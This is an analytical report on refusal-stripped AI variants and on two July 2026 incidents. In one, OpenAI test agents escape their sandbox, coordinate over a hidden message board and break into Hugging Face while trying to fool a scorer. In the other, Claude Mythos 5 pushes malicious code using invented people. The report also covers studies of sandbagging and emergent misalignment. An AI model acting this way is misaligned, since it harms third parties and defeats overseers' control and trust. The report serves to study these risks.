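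Removing refusals takes far less computing than this threshold. Z.ai hasn't said how much computing it took to train GLM-5.3, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, about a sixth of its size, took 2.1 million hours of chip time. If GLM-5.3 had needed only that much, the threshold would be 700,000 hours, or about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic's conversion used 2,200 hours, about 0.3 percent of that.

The test would also miss some forms of capability training. For example, O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on less than a thousandth as much text as the original training used. Only training on the scale of a major developer's post-training could plausibly cross the test's threshold.

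The compute threshold makes more sense as a way to spare ordinary users. Thousands of people fine-tune open models for customer service, translation or research, and it would be absurd to give each of them the duties of a large AI company. A test based on behavior, such as a large drop in refusals, would catch the refusal-stripped copies that the compute test misses. But FAR.AI found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals, so that test would also catch people who didn't know they had removed them.

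## When the variant itself behaves worse

A variant can also cause harm when nobody wants it to. Developers and evaluators often test what models can do by running them with fewer safeguards than customers get. Many of these tests use *agents*, models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. In July 2026, agents in two such tests acted against real organisations and people, although nobody had asked them to.

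### Harm without a malicious user

The latency argument is weaker for this kind of harm. In its strongest form, it holds that one more stripped copy of an open model adds little because anyone who wants one can make it. But a copy causes this kind of harm only when someone runs it, so a company whose test agent breaks into someone else's servers can't defend itself by saying that others could have built the same agent. The agent should be compared with what the company would otherwise have run, which is usually the original model or nothing.

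The calculation therefore leaves out would-be attackers and their alternatives:

added hazard = n × (m_v − m_o) × H

Here n is the number of times the company runs the variant, m_v is the chance that a single run does serious unintended harm, m_o is the same chance for whatever the company would have run instead, and H is the average harm. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents, m_o is one in 100,000 and m_v is one in 10,000. It should expect 0.2 incidents with the original and two with the variant. Someone who tried the variant a few hundred times beforehand would probably see no incidents.

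The argument's second premise, that stripping refusals adds nothing dangerous to the weights, is also weaker here. The evidence for it concerned knowledge, and fine-tuning could change how a model behaves without changing what it knows about chemistry. Even if some prompt would have brought out the same bad behavior in the original, as a defender of the argument might reply, that behavior does no harm unless something brings it out, and the company isn't trying to do that.

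### What else changes when refusals go

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. OpenAI found the same effect after training models to give wrong answers in any one of many narrow fields, but not after training them to give right ones. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning on its o3-mini model, the effect was strongest in a helpful-only version. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it "far from universal" among 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters.

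Training a model to comply with harmful requests is also narrow training, so it might have similar side effects. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Omar Khursheed, Baram Sosis and Fabien Roger looked for them in five existing variants. Two were versions of Alibaba's Qwen models: Zhao and Dong's Jinx and an abliterated Qwen3.5. The others were helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers asked each variant eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' work, and also tested for power-seeking, flattery and other behavior.

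Jinx did worst. It often gave extreme answers to the eight questions, such as advising users to do something dangerous or criminal, or wishing for world domination. It sometimes cited instructions to "ignore human laws and values" that nobody had given it. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely, and most of these expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. That preference would be worrying in an agent that can change its own restrictions, though it sounds harmless in a chatbot. The abliterated Qwen was also somewhat misaligned. The problem with the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 was instead that it still often refused.

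These comparisons can't show what caused the differences, because outsiders don't know how the developers made most of these variants. The researchers therefore trained their own, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used examples of compliance with harmful requests, plus mathematics problems to preserve general ability. These models were misaligned too, and generally became more so as training went on. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, they saw no egregious misalignment. This is good evidence that training on compliance with harmful requests, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the misalignment.

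How much worse a variant behaves may depend on how its refusals were removed. Someone who had spent a week on similar experiments commented on the study, reporting that editing the weights left a model's other tendencies largely intact, while fine-tuning on harmful answers made it somewhat misaligned. The commenter also found that training on plain, neutral answers did much less damage than training on obedient or enthusiastic ones. This evidence is informal, and the abliterated Qwen in the main study is a partial counterexample to the claim about editing weights.

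Removing refusals can also reveal existing bad behavior. On topics the Chinese government considers sensitive, the original Qwen3.5 used the government's framing 72.5 percent of the time and refused another 21 percent of the time. The abliterated version never refused, and used that framing 96.5 percent of the time. The model had probably learned the propaganda it gave in place of refusals before the edit.

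Two of the study's other findings matter to a company that uses helpful-only models for testing. One concerns *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The researchers assigned models a goal and gave them simple arithmetic problems, along with information suggesting that a good score would interfere with the goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version. If a helpful-only model did this in a test of dangerous capabilities, the original would look safer than it is.

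Most of the variants also kept helping with harmful requests even when the developer instructed them to refuse, although they followed other instructions. A developer therefore can't count on restoring the lost caution by adding a sentence to the prompt.

Better training fixed much of this. The researchers wrote a constitution describing a model that complies with requests but has a stable, decent character, and trained models on questions about it. They also trained some of the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution. Misalignment fell and compliance stayed high, so removing refusals doesn't have to cause emergent misalignment. But the models trained on the documents sandbagged more, occasionally because of a goal nobody had assigned.

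The study measured answers and behavior in simulated situations. A chatbot can talk about world domination without acting on it, and the results don't show how often a strong helpful-only agent would take harmful action during real work.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working exploit. The agents ran in a closed environment without direct internet access. They got out of it and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later published a technical report with these dates:

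| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with a spreadsheet task tries to get past its network limits and fails |
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool flags activity from an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service |
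| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process data for Hugging Face and obtained passwords and keys for its live systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's computing infrastructure. They also used passwords they had found exposed online to access accounts at other companies, and attacked OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was not affected.

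Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI took a week from the last major activity at Hugging Face to realise that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI invited two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part, but once some agents had found a way into Hugging Face, over 90 percent of those already active on the message board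 quickly joined in. An estimate of m_v from agents working alone would have missed how one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did.

The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many already had a way to produce the right answers but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to METR, the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

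METR's investigation has limits. It mostly covered 7 to 13 July, and METR did not check OpenAI's own report. There were so many long transcripts that METR delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models responsible for the intrusion. METR found errors in the model's work and cannot rule out deliberate distortion.

### What the missing safeguards contributed

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". Other evidence suggests that this mostly refers to filters rather than to refusal-stripped variants. About 95 percent of the attacking agents used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that Sol was not a helpful-only model, although its cyber filters were off. METR understood that the research model wasn't helpful-only either, but OpenAI removed some details of that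 model's training from METR's account.

It is unclear why Sol attempted ExploitGym's tasks. In OpenAI's tests for vetted customers, Sol itself refused nearly all advanced hacking requests even with the cyber filters lifted. It may have refused less in ExploitGym because ExploitGym is plainly an exercise, or OpenAI may have also weakened its refusals for the test.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have detected the activity. It says its filters would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. A reviewing model, which checks an agent's risky actions before they take effect, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried it on. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software from its coding product, the tendency to attack outside systems fell, in the largest drop by a factor of more than 100. METR did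 not investigate whether the safeguards would have detected the activity, but thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

The claim about filters is true but doesn't show much, since the filters would have blocked the assigned task too. The other two results are more useful because those safeguards could stay on during a test. The hundredfold reduction is preliminary, and it comes from a company with an interest in showing that its products are safe. It also depends on the model following instructions to stay within bounds. Most of the helpful-only models in Khursheed, Sosis and Roger's study did not follow such instructions when they concerned harmful requests, so the same precaution might be much less effective on a stripped variant.

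All three of these safeguards are outside the weights, so we can learn little from them about whether stronger refusals in the weights would have prevented the intrusion. The events of May suggest that refusals weren't the main problem. The agent that tried to get past its network limits on 8 May was completing a spreadsheet and needed linked files it couldn't reach. Agents that started leaving messages a few days later needed a missing protein database. By 26 May, agents were using other people's exposed Hugging Face passwords to create pages on the site. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but these requests were harmless, and the agents came up with the harmful actions themselves.

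However, the May episodes don't show that filters would have failed. OpenAI says its training runs often lack the safeguards its products have, so these agents may have had no filters either.

OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were ones no model has ever solved, though these make up only 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked.

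OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In some training tasks, the model earned rewards after breaking out of the bounds OpenAI intended, and OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the model's training runs. This is a side effect of training for capability, so a developer could make an agent better at long, difficult tasks, leave its refusals alone, and still make it more likely to attack a stranger's computer.

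The agents' reasoning also suggests that their ordinary safety training was not enough to stop them. METR reports that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

### Mythos 5 in the British test

Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AISI had a similar problem with a model from another company. It was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to break in and retrieve a piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

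According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

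| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to this, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't fully. OpenAI (2026) says Sol reused an access key that another company's agent had left in public.

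Anthropic had not stripped this model's refusals, since Mythos 5 shares its weights with Fable 5. AISI says the models it tested are not commercially available in that configuration, but Anthropic offers its vetted security customers something close to it.

AISI's technical report lists the disabled safeguards among five possible contributing factors, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Another is that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed for the task.

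iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's recorded reasoning from one run, in which it considered the software site GitHub more likely to be real. This weakens the possible excuse that the model took everything for a simulation, though it still seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the test.

AISI examined this excuse by replaying the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So the model could recognise the harm but didn't act on that knowledge, much like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

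The replays found similar problems in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most aggressive. Newer models behaved better. AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models more often recognise that they are being tested. If the second is right, a good result in a replay is weak evidence of how the model would behave in real work.

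Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It gives the same explanation for some earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The evaluators had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them.

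Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. At AISI, the rate for Mythos 5 was about one run in five. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because many of the 141,000 runs may never have reached the internet, several models produced them, and AISI also counted less serious actions. But hacking tests normally run without cyber filters, so the lack of filters alone can't explain such a large difference. Their absence made it easier for an agent's bad decision to become a real attack, while the model, the task and the instructions affected how often the agent made such a decision.

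### Altered weights or missing filters?

The two July incidents could easily pass for evidence about refusal-stripped variants. The published accounts point to missing system safeguards instead.

| Model and test | Altered to remove refusals? | Missing system safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research model, OpenAI's test | Apparently not, but trained for persistence | Cyber filters, product instructions, review of actions |
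| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's test | Apparently not | Cyber filters, product instructions, review of actions |
| Claude Mythos 5, AISI's test | No | Cyber filters |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's test | Apparently not | Cyber filters |

The incidents therefore help to estimate m_o for an original model without system safeguards, which is uncomfortably high for some models and tasks. They don't measure how much stripping the refusals would add. The study of helpful-only models gives some reason to expect an increase, especially after crude fine-tuning, but its evidence comes from conversations and simulations. A direct test would run an original model and its helpful-only version on the same long tasks, in the same sealed environment with the same filters off, and count how often each went beyond its instructions.

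OpenAI and AISI had to switch safeguards off for their tests, but someone who runs a downloaded open model as an agent starts without a developer's filters, a reviewing model or a security team watching the traffic.
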